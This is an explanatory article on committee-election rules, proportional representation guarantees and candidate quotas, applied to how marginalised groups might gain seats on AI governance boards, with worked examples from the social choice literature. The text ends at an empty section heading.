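# Electing AI governance boards under quotas: what research on committee elections says about representing marginalised groups

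## What is a committee election, and what counts as representing a group?

A committee election is a vote that fills a fixed number of seats from a list of candidates. Researchers also call it multiwinner voting. Parliamentary elections are the best-known example. Others include a scientific society choosing its steering committee and a jury choosing the finalists for a prize. Economists and political scientists have long studied such elections, and computer scientists have more recently joined them in a field called computational social choice. Some of these researchers study what happens to small groups of voters and how to guarantee seats to particular groups. A common way to guarantee seats is a quota, which sets a minimum (a floor) or maximum (a ceiling) number of seats for candidates with a given attribute, such as women or people from developing countries. Some electoral systems also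 use "quota" for the number of votes that earns a seat, though "seat threshold" is a less confusing name for that number.

The problem also arises for AI governance boards, the standing bodies that oversee or formally advise on AI development or regulation. Some are international expert panels, like the UN's scientific panel on AI. Others advise a regulator, like the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act, or sit inside a company, like a board of directors. Their membership is disputed because there are few seats while AI affects nearly everyone, and because people disagree about what the seats are for. People who think a panel exists to judge evidence will want the strongest scientists on it, while those who think it should speak for the people AI affects will look at which regions and communities are missing. Most of these boards appoint their members, so results proved about elections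 are only predictions when applied to these boards.

### Candidates, ballots and rules

The basic model has *m* candidates, *n* voters and *k* committee seats. Each voter casts a ballot. On an approval ballot, the voter marks every candidate they support, without ranking them. On a ranked ballot, the voter orders all the candidates from best to worst. A voting rule takes the ballots and *k* and returns a committee of exactly *k* candidates. Sometimes it returns several tied committees, and a tie-break then picks one.

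Approval ballots take much less effort than full rankings, but they record less about voters' preferences. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, point out that a voter cannot mark two candidates as a good team, or as a pair who should never serve together. An unmarked name is also ambiguous, since the voter may be indifferent to that candidate or strongly opposed. This loses information about small groups, because a community that has never heard of a candidate and a community that fears the same candidate would both leave the name unmarked.

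### Three aims, and a rule for each

Even when every ballot is known, it is not obvious who should win. In *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, Lackner and Skowron (2017) give an example with 100 voters, five candidates and three seats. Sixty-six voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, another 33 approve only *d*, and one approves only *e*. The committee {*a*, *b*, *c*} has the candidates with the most support, but 34 voters approve none of its members. With {*a*, *d*, *e*}, every voter approves at least one member, but the group of 66 gets only one of the three seats. The committee {*a*, *b*, *d*} comes closest to giving each group seats in proportion to its support.

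Each of those committees serves a different aim. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting*, call these aims excellence, diversity and proportional representation. When the aim is excellence, voters act like expert judges and each candidate is judged separately, so two nearly identical candidates should both get in or both stay out. A diverse committee has room for at most one of them, just as a city that might put its only fire station in the centre would not put all its stations there if it could build several. Under proportional representation, each member has a constituency of about *n*/*k* voters, who may live in one place or simply vote alike.

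"Diversity" here means covering as many voters as possible. It does not directly depend on the members' sex, origin or profession, so a committee of five men could score perfectly, and "cover" is a safer word for it.

The simplest rule for excellence is top-*k* approval, which seats the *k* candidates with the most approvals. Under this rule, a committee W gets one point from voter *i* for each member that voter approves. This gives |A(*i*) ∩ W| points, where A(*i*) is the set of candidates voter *i* approves, and the committee with the highest total over all voters wins. The counterpart for ranked ballots is *k*-Borda. With *m* candidates, a candidate in position *p* on a ballot earns *m* − *p* points from it, and the *k* candidates with the highest totals win.

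Chamberlin–Courant is the standard rule for cover. With approval ballots, a committee scores one point for each voter who approves at least one of its members, however many they approve. With ranked ballots, each voter contributes the Borda points they give to the committee member they rank highest.

Proportional approval voting falls in between. A voter who approves *x* members of a committee adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*x* points to its score, so the voter's first representative is worth one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele devised the rule in the 1890s.

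Applied to the 100 voters, the three formulas give these scores:

| Committee | Top-*k* approval | Proportional approval voting | Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 198 | 121 | 66 |
| {*a*, *b*, *d*} | 165 | 132 | 99 |
| {*a*, *d*, *e*} | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The highest score in each column wins, so each rule elects a different committee from the same ballots. (Swapping *a*, *b* and *c* produces ties because they have identical support.) The columns differ only in how much a voter's second and third representatives count. Top-*k* approval counts them in full and Chamberlin–Courant counts them as zero.

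Lackner and Skowron showed that a rule gives more weight to majorities if it discounts the value of extra representatives less than proportional approval voting does, and favours minorities if it discounts that value more. They also proved that, among rules that add up points voter by voter in this way, proportional approval voting is the only one that agrees with the D'Hondt method when voters fall into separate camps with separate candidates. D'Hondt, a common way of sharing out parliamentary seats between parties, divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the largest results.

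With ranked ballots, too, different aims can lead to different committees. In an example from Faliszewski and colleagues, six voters rank five candidates for two seats. Candidate *b* has the highest Borda total, 17 points, and *k*-Borda elects *b* and *c*. Chamberlin–Courant leaves out *b* and elects *a* and *c*, because every voter ranks one of those two first or second. If there were only one seat, Chamberlin–Courant would elect *b*, so *b* loses its place when a second seat is added. This would be a serious defect in shortlisting, where *Properties of multiwinner voting rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an important requirement that anyone on a list of *k* stays on it when the list grows to *k* + 1.

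Giving every voter somebody they approve can mean excluding candidates with more support. In one example from Lackner and Skowron's book, 12 voters elect a committee of four. Only one committee includes somebody for every voter, and it seats two people with a single supporter each while leaving out two candidates with four supporters each. Proportional approval voting seats both candidates with four supporters but leaves two voters with nobody they approve.

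Voting rules are harder to sort by aim than their formulas suggest. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) uses the same three headings but calls its sorting subjective, and it lists Chamberlin–Courant under both diversity and proportionality. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) compares rules by the committees they elect instead of using these headings. Top-*k* approval and Chamberlin–Courant were among the rules whose committees differed most. Committees from proportional rules fell between those two, often closer to top-*k* approval. A small group that gets top-*k* approval replaced with a proportional rule may therefore see less change than it hoped for.

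### Resembling a group and acting for it

None of these rules uses information about who the candidates are. If *d* is the only woman on the list, the rules treat her as they would a man with the same 33 approvals. Whether her seat represents women depends on what "represents" means, which political theorists have debated for decades.

Most accounts of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Two of the senses she distinguished matter most here. Descriptive representation means having members who share a group's characteristics, and it is judged by how closely they resemble the group. Substantive representation means having members who advance the group's interests, whoever those members are, and it is judged by how far the policies they promote serve the group.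 Pitkin also wrote about formal representation, which concerns how a representative gets the position and who can remove them, and symbolic representation, which depends on whether the people represented accept the person as standing for them.

Pitkin was sceptical of descriptive representation, and thought people should choose representatives for what they do, since resemblance gives no basis for holding anyone to account. In the best-known reply, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) argued that disadvantaged groups gain from having their own members in office in at least four contexts. In two of them, where a group mistrusts outsiders or its interests have not yet taken clear shape, a member of the group represents its interests better because they communicate better with the group and know its situation from experience. The other two are a history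 of political subordination and low legitimacy, where having members of the group in office shows that such people can rule and strengthens the group's attachment to the political system. Mansbridge accepted that descriptive representation can have drawbacks, and thought them most worth accepting in these contexts.

Groups also contain subgroups, and giving a group one seat can hide the fact that some of them go unrepresented. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, gave the example of a Latino representative who ends up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

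Relia (2021), in *DiRe Committee*, draws a related distinction between groups of candidates and groups of voters, and allows a requirement for each that a computer can check. A quota applies to the candidates, for example by requiring at least one woman on the committee. A representation constraint requires at least one member to come from the committee that a given group of voters would have elected by itself, whatever that member's own attributes. Relia distinguishes a woman on the committee from a candidate whom women prefer, who may or may not be a woman.

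Relia's example has two seats, two male candidates (*c*₁ and *c*₂), two female candidates (*c*₃ and *c*₄), three voters in California and one in Illinois. The candidates' Borda scores are 9, 8, 4 and 3, respectively. Without any requirements, the two men win with 17 points. That committee represents both states, because the Illinois voter ranks *c*₂ second, but it has no woman. Requiring one member of each sex changes the winners to {*c*₁, *c*₃}, with 13 points, and leaves Illinois without either of its two favourites. The best score for a committee that meets this requirement and also represents both states is 12.

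A representation constraint does not guarantee substantive representation. It is based on whom a group prefers when it votes, and those members may do nothing for the group once elected. It also requires someone to name the groups in advance, whereas proportional rules treat any voters who support the same candidates as a group.

### What "marginalised" can mean

People use "marginalised" for groups in quite different positions, and the 100-voter election is enough to tell them apart.

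The 33 supporters of *d* make up a third of the electorate, but top-*k* approval gives them no seat because the other 66 voters agree with each other. Under proportional approval voting, a third seat for the 66 would add 22 points to the committee's score, while a first seat for the 33 would add 33, so *d* gets in. Nobody has to reserve a seat or decide who counts as a member of the group. But the 33 do have to agree on a candidate. If each of them approved a different one, no proportional rule would have to give them a seat. Justified representation, the usual formal guarantee, likewise applies only to sufficiently large groups of voters who approve a candidate in common.

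Proportionality does little to help a group as small as the lone supporter of *e*. If the two larger camps had as many candidates as they could use, proportional approval voting would not seat *e* until the committee had about a hundred members. Chamberlin–Courant seats *e* on a committee of three, but only because there are no more camps than seats. With two seats, it elects *a* and *d*. To be guaranteed a seat, a very small group needs a quota or a representation constraint, and someone has to decide, for reasons other than its number of votes, that the group should have one.

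Suppose that *d* is not on the list of candidates. The 33 voters then have no one to approve, and every rule described above leaves them unrepresented. A quota can't help them either, because in Relia's model the floor for a group can't exceed the number of its members who are standing, which here is zero. Nobody could detect the problem from the ballots, since 33 voters who disliked every candidate would also hand in blank ones. Any remedy has to come before the vote, through the rules on who may stand and who may nominate, or through paying representatives, a practice the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a way to let ordinary citizens afford to take part.

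## How far does a proportional voting rule protect a small group without quotas?

As the 33 supporters of *d* showed, a large enough group that agrees on a candidate can win a seat without a quota. Researchers have worked out exactly how large the group must be for a given number of seats, and they express this as a guarantee, which a committee either meets or fails to meet.

### Justified representation

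Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, defined a basic form of proportionality called justified representation. With *n* voters and *k* seats, a committee satisfies it if, whenever at least *n*/*k* voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves a member of the committee. Dividing *k* seats among *n* voters gives one seat for every *n*/*k* voters, so a group of that size that agrees on a candidate should have some representation.

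A simple procedure always finds such a committee. It elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside every ballot that approves that candidate, and repeats with the remaining ballots. Suppose that after *k* rounds a group of *n*/*k* voters with a common candidate approved none of the winners. Their ballots were never set aside, so their candidate had at least *n*/*k* approvals in every round. Each winner had at least as many, so each round removed at least *n*/*k* ballots. No ballots would then remain after *k* rounds, which contradicts the group's ballots never being set aside. A finished committee is also easy to check by counting, for each losing candidate, the supporters who approve nobody on the committee. The committee fails if any count reaches *n*/*k*.

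The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only one voter in the group to approve of an elected member. Aziz and colleagues showed that it is sometimes impossible to give every voter in every qualifying group a member they approve of. For example, 12 voters might fill three seats from four candidates arranged in a circle. Each candidate has four supporters, of whom two approve of nobody else, one also approves of the candidate on the left, and one also approves of the candidate on the right. Each group of supporters has exactly *n*/*k* voters, so all four groups qualify. Any three winners leave out the two voters who approve of only the losing candidate.

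Justified representation also doesn't guarantee a large group more than one seat. In another of their examples, 98 voters approve *a* and *b*, one approves *c*, one approves *d*, and there are three seats. The committee {*a*, *c*, *d*} meets the guarantee, although the 98 voters have one member and the other two voters have two between them. Extended justified representation rules this out by requiring, for every whole number ℓ up to *k*, that in any group of at least ℓ × *n*/*k* voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one voter approves ℓ or more members of the committee. The extension stops small groups from taking seats that large groups have earned, but it adds nothing for a group entitled to a single seat, because with ℓ = 1 it is the same as justified representation.

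Proportional approval voting satisfies both versions. To prove the basic one, suppose that *s* voters approve candidate *c* but nobody on the winning committee. Adding *c* would raise the committee's score by at least *s* points. If a voter approves *j* members, removing any one of them lowers the score by 1/*j* of a point for that voter, which adds up to one point across the *j* possible removals. The *s* voters contribute nothing to these losses, so the losses from removing each of the *k* members in turn add up to at most *n* − *s* points. Removing at least one of the members therefore loses no more than (*n* − *s*)/*k* points. If *s* is at least *n*/*k*, then *s* is larger than (*n* − *s*)/*k*, so swapping that member for *c* would raise the score, and the committee could not have won.

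Aziz and colleagues also proved that the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are the only ones that achieve the extended version. If later representatives count for more than this, a group of *n*/*k* voters can get no representative, and if they count for less, a larger group can get too few.

| Rule | Justified representation | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* approval | Fails with three or more seats | Fails |
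| Chamberlin–Courant | Satisfies | Fails |
| Proportional approval voting | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Sequential proportional approval voting | Satisfies with up to five seats | Fails |
| Method of equal shares | Satisfies | Satisfies |

Sequential proportional approval voting adds members one at a time, each time choosing the candidate who raises the score most. It is much easier to count than the full rule, and Sweden used it briefly in the early 1900s. However, it can deny a minority a seat that its size should guarantee. Aziz and colleagues constructed an election with 1,199 voters and ten seats in which 120 voters, just above the 119.9 needed for a seat, all approve only the same candidate, who is not elected. Later work found that six is the smallest number of seats at which such failures occur.

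With *n* voters and *k* seats, the method of equal shares gives every voter a budget of 1 and charges *n*/*k* for each seat. A candidate can be elected if their supporters can jointly pay for the seat, and the candidate who costs each supporter least is elected first.

### How many votes earn a seat

The figure *n*/*k* is higher than it needs to be. With one seat, it equals the whole electorate, so justified representation would protect only a unanimous group. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, studied the same guarantees with a lower threshold, under which a group qualifies if it has more than *n*/(*k* + 1) voters. With one seat, any majority qualifies. Researchers call *n*/*k* the Hare quota and *n*/(*k* + 1) the Droop quota. Australia, Ireland and Malta use the Droop quota in national elections with ranked ballots.

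The proof for proportional approval voting also establishes the lower threshold, because (*n* − *s*)/*k* is smaller than *s* whenever *s* is larger than *n*/(*k* + 1). No rule can guarantee a lower threshold in every election, because if the voters form *k* + 1 equal blocs with separate candidates, *k* seats leave at least one bloc unrepresented.

If the members of a group all approve the same candidate and make up a share *p* of the voters, the guarantee therefore covers them when the number of seats *k* is larger than 1/*p* − 1. A group with 12% of the voters needs a board of at least eight seats, and one with 5% needs a board of at least 20.

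For each of seven guarantees in this family, Casey and Elkind found a rule that meets it at the lower threshold. Proportional approval voting meets the two defined here without modification. The standard method of equal shares can fail even the basic guarantee at that threshold, which Casey and Elkind fix by giving voters slightly larger budgets.

They also simulated elections with 500 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats, where the thresholds are 50 and 46 votes. Committees drawn at random met the basic guarantee nearly as often at 46 as at 50. The standard method of equal shares rarely violated that guarantee at 46, but in many settings the method rarely or never met a stronger guarantee about several seats. On a committee of ten, then, the choice of threshold makes little difference to a group seeking its first seat. It matters more on a small board, such as one with three seats and 100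 voters, where the thresholds are 34 and 26 votes.

### Three blocs of voters

Suppose 100 voters form blocs of 64, 24 and 12. Each bloc has enough candidates to fill every seat, and its voters approve only those candidates. Top-*k* approval then gives every seat to the bloc of 64, however many seats there are.

Because the blocs have separate candidates, proportional approval voting allocates seats in the same way as the D'Hondt method. The table shows how many points each additional seat for a bloc would add to the committee's score, and each of the *k* largest numbers gives its bloc one seat.

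| Bloc | ÷1 | ÷2 | ÷3 | ÷4 | ÷5 | ÷6 | ÷7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 voters | 64 | 32 | 21.3 | 16 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| 24 voters | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 12 voters | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.7 |

With five seats, the largest numbers are 64, 32, 24, 21.3 and 16, so the blocs get four, one and no seats. With nine seats, the list continues with 12.8, 12, 12 and 10.7, and the blocs get six, two and one.

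| Seats (*k*) | *n*/*k* | *n*/(*k* + 1) | Seats for the blocs of 64, 24 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16.7 | 4, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 5, 1, 0 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 5, 2, 0 or 5, 1, 1 (tie) |
| 8 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 5, 2, 1 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 10 | 6, 2, 1 |

The smallest bloc is guaranteed a seat when *k* is at least 8. At *k* = 8, its 12 votes exceed *n*/(*k* + 1) but not *n*/*k*. A seat then costs 12.5 under the standard method of equal shares, so 12 voters with a budget of 1 each could not afford one. They could with Casey and Elkind's larger budget of about 1.12 each.

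If the 12 split into two blocs of six with separate candidates, each bloc's first seat is worth six points, less than the 9.1 points of a seventh seat for the 64. With nine seats, the 64 get seven, the second-largest bloc gets two, and the blocs of six get none. The committee needs 15 members to guarantee a seat for at least one of these blocs, and 16 to guarantee a seat for both.

The group had 12% of the votes throughout, but it lost its seat once because the committee was smaller and once because its members disagreed. This suggests that if an AI governance board elected by proportional vote were cut from nine seats to five, the change could leave a community of this size without a seat, even if no voter changed their mind about a candidate.

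At *k* = 5, extended justified representation requires only three seats for the 64 and one for the 24, which leaves one seat over. Proportional approval voting gives that seat to the 64 because 64/4 is more than 12, but a committee split three, one and one would also meet the requirement.

### Voters who are scattered, divided or without a candidate

Approval ballots make agreement easier because the two blocs of six don't need the same favourite. If all 12 voters also approved one compromise candidate, they would again be a group of 12 with a candidate in common, and with nine seats the board would have to include someone whom at least one of them had approved.

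A marginalised group can still lose the one candidate who is distinctively its own if some of its members also approve a candidate popular with the majority. Suppose all 12 approve *e*, but half of them also approve one of the candidates of the 64. With nine seats, *e* now adds only nine points, six from the voters with no other approved member and half a point from each of the others. A seventh member for the 64 adds 9.1, so *e* loses, and six voters have no member they approve. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because those six are too few to qualify by themselves and the other six already have an approved member.

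Where the group's members live matters only when organisers divide the electorate into regions. Suppose 300 voters fill nine seats, and a group of 36 approve the same candidates. In a single election, the group exceeds the threshold of 30 votes for a seat. If the organisers instead create three regions, each with 100 voters, three seats and 12 members of the group, the threshold in each region is 25 votes, so the group wins nothing.

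Members of a group may approve overlapping sets of candidates but have too few in common to be guaranteed their full share of seats. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 20 voters and ten seats, so every two voters are entitled to one seat. Six voters approve *x*₁. Three of them also approve *y*, and the other three also approve *z*. The remaining 14 voters all approve the same nine other candidates. Proportional approval voting elects *x*₁ and those nine, so each of the six has one approved member. Six voters are enough for three seats, and electing *x*₁, *y* and *z* would give each of them two approved members. Extended justified representation does not rule out the actual result, because the six have only one candidate in common.

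A stronger condition, the core, does cover it. A committee is in the core if no coalition could use the seats its size would earn to form a smaller committee that everyone in the coalition prefers. Here, replacing two of the nine with *y* and *z* produces a committee in the core. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that every approval election has such a committee, which had been the field's central open question. It also gave an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time does not grow exponentially with the size of the election. Groups whose members agree only in part can thus have firmer protection than proportional approval voting gives them. But the core does not protect coalitions of fewer than *n*/*k* voters, which earn no seats under this definition, or voters who have no candidate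 to approve.

### Groups below the threshold

No rule can guarantee seats to groups smaller than *n*/(*k* + 1) in every election, but some committee may protect smaller groups in a particular election. To find out how much smaller, Becker and Frank (2025), in *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting*, multiply the threshold *n*/*k* by a factor α and look for the lowest α at which some committee still meets the guarantee for the ballots cast. For justified representation, this means minimising the size of the largest group of voters who all approve some candidate but approve no one on the committee.

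Becker and Frank give the example of a company with four locations, five staff at each, and a committee of three. Everyone approves a representative for their own location. At each location, a manager, a salesperson and an engineer also approve a company-wide representative for their role, while two working students approve nobody else. Proportional approval voting and Chamberlin–Courant both elect three location representatives, who have five supporters each. The fourth location gets no representative because its five voters do not meet the lower threshold, which requires more than 20/4 = 5. Becker and Frank prefer the three role representatives. The largest unrepresented group with a common candidate is then the two students at any one location.

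It is debatable whether that is fairer. Choosing the location representatives leaves five people without a representative they approve of, while choosing the role representatives leaves eight, all students. The students share a role, but no candidate for students is standing, so the measure counts them as four separate pairs. A marginalised group that is spread across every location and has no candidate of its own could fare worse under this approach than under the ordinary rules.

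A second example avoids this trade-off. It has five seats, 11 candidates and 36 voters arranged in a six-by-six grid. Each row has its own candidate, supported by only the six voters in that row, and five of the six columns have their own candidates in the same way. The usual rules may elect five row candidates, which leaves out six voters who all support the sixth. Electing the five column candidates also leaves out six voters, but no two of them support the same candidate. The value of α is 5/6 for the row committee and 5/36 for the column committee. Whether the rules elect the row committee depends on how they break ties, but a modified example without ties has almost as large a gap.

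Becker and Frank generated 6,400 elections under each of two models, with up to 60 voters and 15 candidates. In one model voters approve candidates at random, and in the other they approve candidates close to them in a space of opinions. For extended justified representation, the best achievable α was often closer to 0 than to 1, so in many elections some committee could have protected groups well below the usual threshold. Proportional approval voting, the method of equal shares and a third proportional rule, Phragmén's, usually did well, but each sometimes produced an α more than four times the best possible. All the elections were artificial, and Becker and Frank name tests on real data as the next step.

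Finding the best committee is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large election, although the paper gives a formulation that standard optimisation software can solve. Finding it would not help the bloc of 12 at *k* = 5 if the aim were extended justified representation, because D'Hondt already gives the lowest possible α when blocs have separate candidates, and it gives the 12 no seat. If the aim were only justified representation, any committee with a member from each bloc would be optimal. The bloc's seat then depends on whether the people choosing the rule think a first seat for 12 voters matters more than a fourth seat for 64.

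### When a united group gets more than its share

A minority may also be underrepresented because another group votes in unison. In *Beyond Lower Quota*, Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026) simulated elections for ten seats with two groups of 50 voters in separate parts of a two-dimensional space. One group had ten candidates nearby and the other had 90. Each voter approved the ten nearest candidates, so ballots were identical in the first group and varied in the second. A proportional share was five seats per group, but across 1,000 simulated elections the second group won far fewer under the usual proportional rules.

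| Rule | Average seats for the varied group, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Method of equal shares | 1.7 to 3.4, depending on how it fills leftover seats |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 3.4 |
| Proportional approval voting | 3.5 |
| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | 4.9 |
| Adams approval voting | 7.5 |

The last two rules adapt older methods of sharing seats between parties. Sainte-Laguë approval voting discounts a voter's extra representatives faster than proportional approval voting does, with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. Adams approval voting first applies Chamberlin–Courant, then uses a more proportional score to choose among the tied committees.

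Baychkov and colleagues defined a formal condition to prevent groups from getting too many seats. A group's proportional share is the number of seats times its fraction of the voters. A committee breaks the condition if every supporter of some member approves of more committee members than that group's share, rounded up, and another candidate could replace that member without pushing the new candidate's supporters over their own limit. Adams approval voting never elects such a committee. Sainte-Laguë approval voting meets a different condition, under which no replacement can bring both candidates' supporters closer to their proportional shares.

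In the divided election with nine seats, proportional approval voting broke the limit by giving the bloc of 64 seven seats, when its share of 5.76 rounds up to six. Sainte-Laguë and Adams would both give the four blocs five, two, one and one seats. On a committee of five, both would also give the united bloc of 12 a seat, with the three blocs getting three, one and one.

This looks like a clear improvement for small groups, but it can reward them for splitting up. With nine seats, either rule gives the 12 one seat if they stay together and two if they split, so a group that understood the count could gain by dividing itself. Under proportional approval voting, a group gains instead by coordinating on identical ballots, as Baychkov and colleagues point out. They also accept that giving half the voters 7.5 of ten seats might count as overrepresentation in the other direction.

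Large groups lose some protection in exchange. Within the broad family of scoring rules studied, only proportional approval voting and refinements of it satisfy a slightly stronger form of extended justified representation. Nobody yet knows whether a rule outside the family could always combine that guarantee with the limit on overrepresentation while filling every seat. A rule that combines them does exist if seats may stay empty.

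### Minority opinions and broadly acceptable candidates

A group can have a committee member it approves of and still have no one who represents what sets it apart. If every voter approves the same inoffensive candidate, electing that person satisfies justified representation for everybody, and the other seats can go to anyone. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an axiom to prevent this, called distinctive representation. It requires justified representation and also that every member have exactly *n*/*k* supporters, rounded up. A member with that many supporters is more likely to represent a particular group than everyone at once.

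Many elections have no such committee, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. The paper therefore defines a local version, which a committee meets if no single swap would replace a member with a candidate whose support is closer to *n*/*k* while keeping justified representation. A search can find one quickly by starting from any committee with justified representation and making such swaps until none remain.

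Tests of the search used 152 elections built from US Supreme Court opinions, 16 from voting experiments in France and 15 synthetic ones. The elections from real data had two to seven seats. One test counted how many different ballots can still be told apart when only the approvals of elected members are visible. On the Supreme Court data, the search was one of the two best methods by this measure, with little loss in the number of voters who approved at least one elected member. This is evidence that the committees preserve differences between ballots, but the data cannot show whether a member chosen this way would voice a minority's opinion.

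The axiom also doesn't lower the threshold for winning a seat. A candidate with fewer than *n*/*k* supporters may not replace one who has at least that many, so the axiom doesn't help the 12 voters at *k* = 5. It helps groups that already qualify for a seat but might otherwise have to share a broadly acceptable candidate with everyone else. Chingoma and colleagues have in mind tasks such as summarising an online debate, where a comment that everybody accepts adds little. On a board whose members have to reach decisions together, broad acceptability may be a reason to elect someone, but under the axiom it would count against them.

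## How do quotas change who is elected?

Unlike a voting rule, a quota can guarantee a seat to a group that is below the threshold or whose members back different candidates, because it applies to the candidates' attributes instead of the ballots. The voting rule then chooses only among the feasible committees, which are those of the right size that meet every quota.

Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), in *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*, and Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, independently proposed almost the same model of this. Each group of candidates *P* has a floor ℓ and a ceiling *u*, and the winner is the committee W that maximises

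score(W), subject to |W| = *k* and ℓ ≤ |W ∩ *P*| ≤ *u* for every group *P*.

The quota method of Celis and colleagues allows a candidate to belong to several groups. It works with any rule that gives each committee a score, including top-*k* approval, proportional approval voting and Chamberlin–Courant. Celis and colleagues left open how to add quotas to rules that elect members in rounds without scoring whole committees. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which transfers ranked ballots from candidates who have already won or lost to the voters' next choices.

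The score can come from something other than an election. Bredereck and colleagues give the example of a research meeting on AI and economics. If the organisers invited people by their number of influential papers, they would probably get a very uniform group of respected AI professors, so they might also require that at least 30% of the guests be junior researchers and at least 40% women. An AI governance board that appoints its members could score the candidates and do the same calculation, although the scores would then reflect the assessors' opinions instead of the voters'.

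### An early design for a governing board

The idea is older than the general model. In the late 1980s a professional association asked the political scientist Steven Brams how it should elect its governing board, because some members thought that certain kinds of member had too few seats. A nominating committee put forward about twice as many candidates as there were seats, and each voter had to choose exactly enough of them to fill the seats. The committee also tried to steer the result. If the board already had too many members of one kind, the committee might nominate little-known people of that kind, who would probably lose. This was in effect an informal quota that the voters couldn't see, and it didn't always work.

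Brams (1990), in *Constrained Approval Voting*, proposed replacing it with approval ballots and open quotas. To illustrate the method, Brams assumed two regions, three specialties and six seats to fill, although the association itself also worked with finer divisions. Multiplying each category's assumed share of the membership by six gives these targets:

| | Specialty X | Specialty Y | Specialty Z | All |
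|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 3.60 |
| Region B | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| All | 2.88 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 6.00 |

Brams rounded each target down to set a floor and up to set a ceiling. Floors on the totals for each region and specialty left 65 ways of dividing the six seats among the six combinations of region and specialty. Adding ceilings on the same totals cut these to 35, and adding floors and ceilings on each combination cut them to ten. Members could approve any candidates, and the permitted board with the most approvals won.

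The choice between the two sets of quotas matters most to the smallest combination, specialty Y in region B, which has 9% of the members in this example. Quotas on the totals alone permit 35 divisions of the seats and guarantee no combination of region and specialty a seat. Adding quotas on the combinations leaves ten divisions and guarantees a seat to three of the six combinations. Region B's Y specialists are not guaranteed one, but they have a seat in seven of the ten divisions, so the result depends on the approval votes. Brams found both versions acceptable and called the choice between them a value judgement.

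The association rejected the system. Most of the committee considering reform thought that sorting members into categories conflicted with the association's view of itself as a single body. The association continued to engineer the list of nominees to balance the board, without a rule that members could inspect. Brams also attributed the rejection to timing, since there was no crisis, and to most of the people deciding not having worked on the design.

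### Two quotas and the person who falls between them

A board can meet separate quotas for two attributes without seating anyone who has both. Suppose seven candidates are competing for four seats, and each possible board is scored by the total number of approvals its members receive.

| Candidate | Description | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | Northern man | 90 |
| B | Northern man | 85 |
| C | Northern woman | 70 |
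| D | Northern woman | 65 |
| E | Southern man | 60 |
| F | Southern man | 55 |
| G | Southern woman | 25 |

The winner depends on the floors:

| Floors | Winning committee | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | ABCD | 310 |
| Two women | ABCD | 310 |
| Two southerners | ABEF | 290 |
| Two women and two southerners | CDEF | 250 |
| Two women, two southerners and one southern woman | ACEG | 245 |

The minimum for women alone doesn't lower the winning committee's total approvals, and the minimum for southerners alone lowers it by 20. Applying both lowers it by 60, because the best committee that meets the minimum for women, ABCD, has no southerners, and the best that meets the minimum for southerners, ABEF, has no women. Testing quotas one at a time can therefore be misleading. In one test in *DiRe Committee*, Relia found that a committee could keep 99% of the best score while meeting either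 a quota on candidates or a representation constraint for voters, but that no committee could meet both.

The committee CDEF meets both floors with northern women and southern men. G, a southern woman, would count towards both floors and free a seat for A, the most popular candidate. But A and G have 115 approvals between them, fewer than the 120 for D and F, so G is not elected. She would need more than 30 approvals to win a seat without a quota of her own. An intersectional quota, which is a quota for people who share two or more attributes, elects her with 25.

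Whether that is a large loss depends on what one counts. The two ordinary floors reduce total approvals by 19% and remove both of the most popular candidates. The intersectional floor removes only five more approvals and brings A back. But it also seats G, who has 25 approvals, while B, D and F, with 85, 65 and 55, are not elected. B's supporters can fairly complain that their candidate had more than three times as many approvals as G. D and F lose their seats even though they belong to the groups the other two floors were meant to help.

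The totals also don't show which voters lose out. Relia (2022) warns in *Fairly Allocating Utility in Constrained Multiwinner Elections* that the candidates chosen to meet a quota may systematically leave historically disadvantaged voters worse off than others. If southern women had mostly approved B, for instance, they would gain a member who resembles them under ACEG but lose one they had approved.

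The same gap appears in an example that Celis and colleagues use to show quotas working well. In it, 200 voters rank eight candidates, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule is used to fill four seats. Without quotas, the winners are four men, two white and two African-American, with a score of 1,400. Requiring two men, two women, two white members and two African-American members lowers the best score to 1,300. Their committee has one person from each combination of sex and ethnicity. But a committee of two white women and two African-American men also meets every quota and scores 1,300, so whether an African-American woman gets a seat depends on the tie-break.

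### Finding the winning committee

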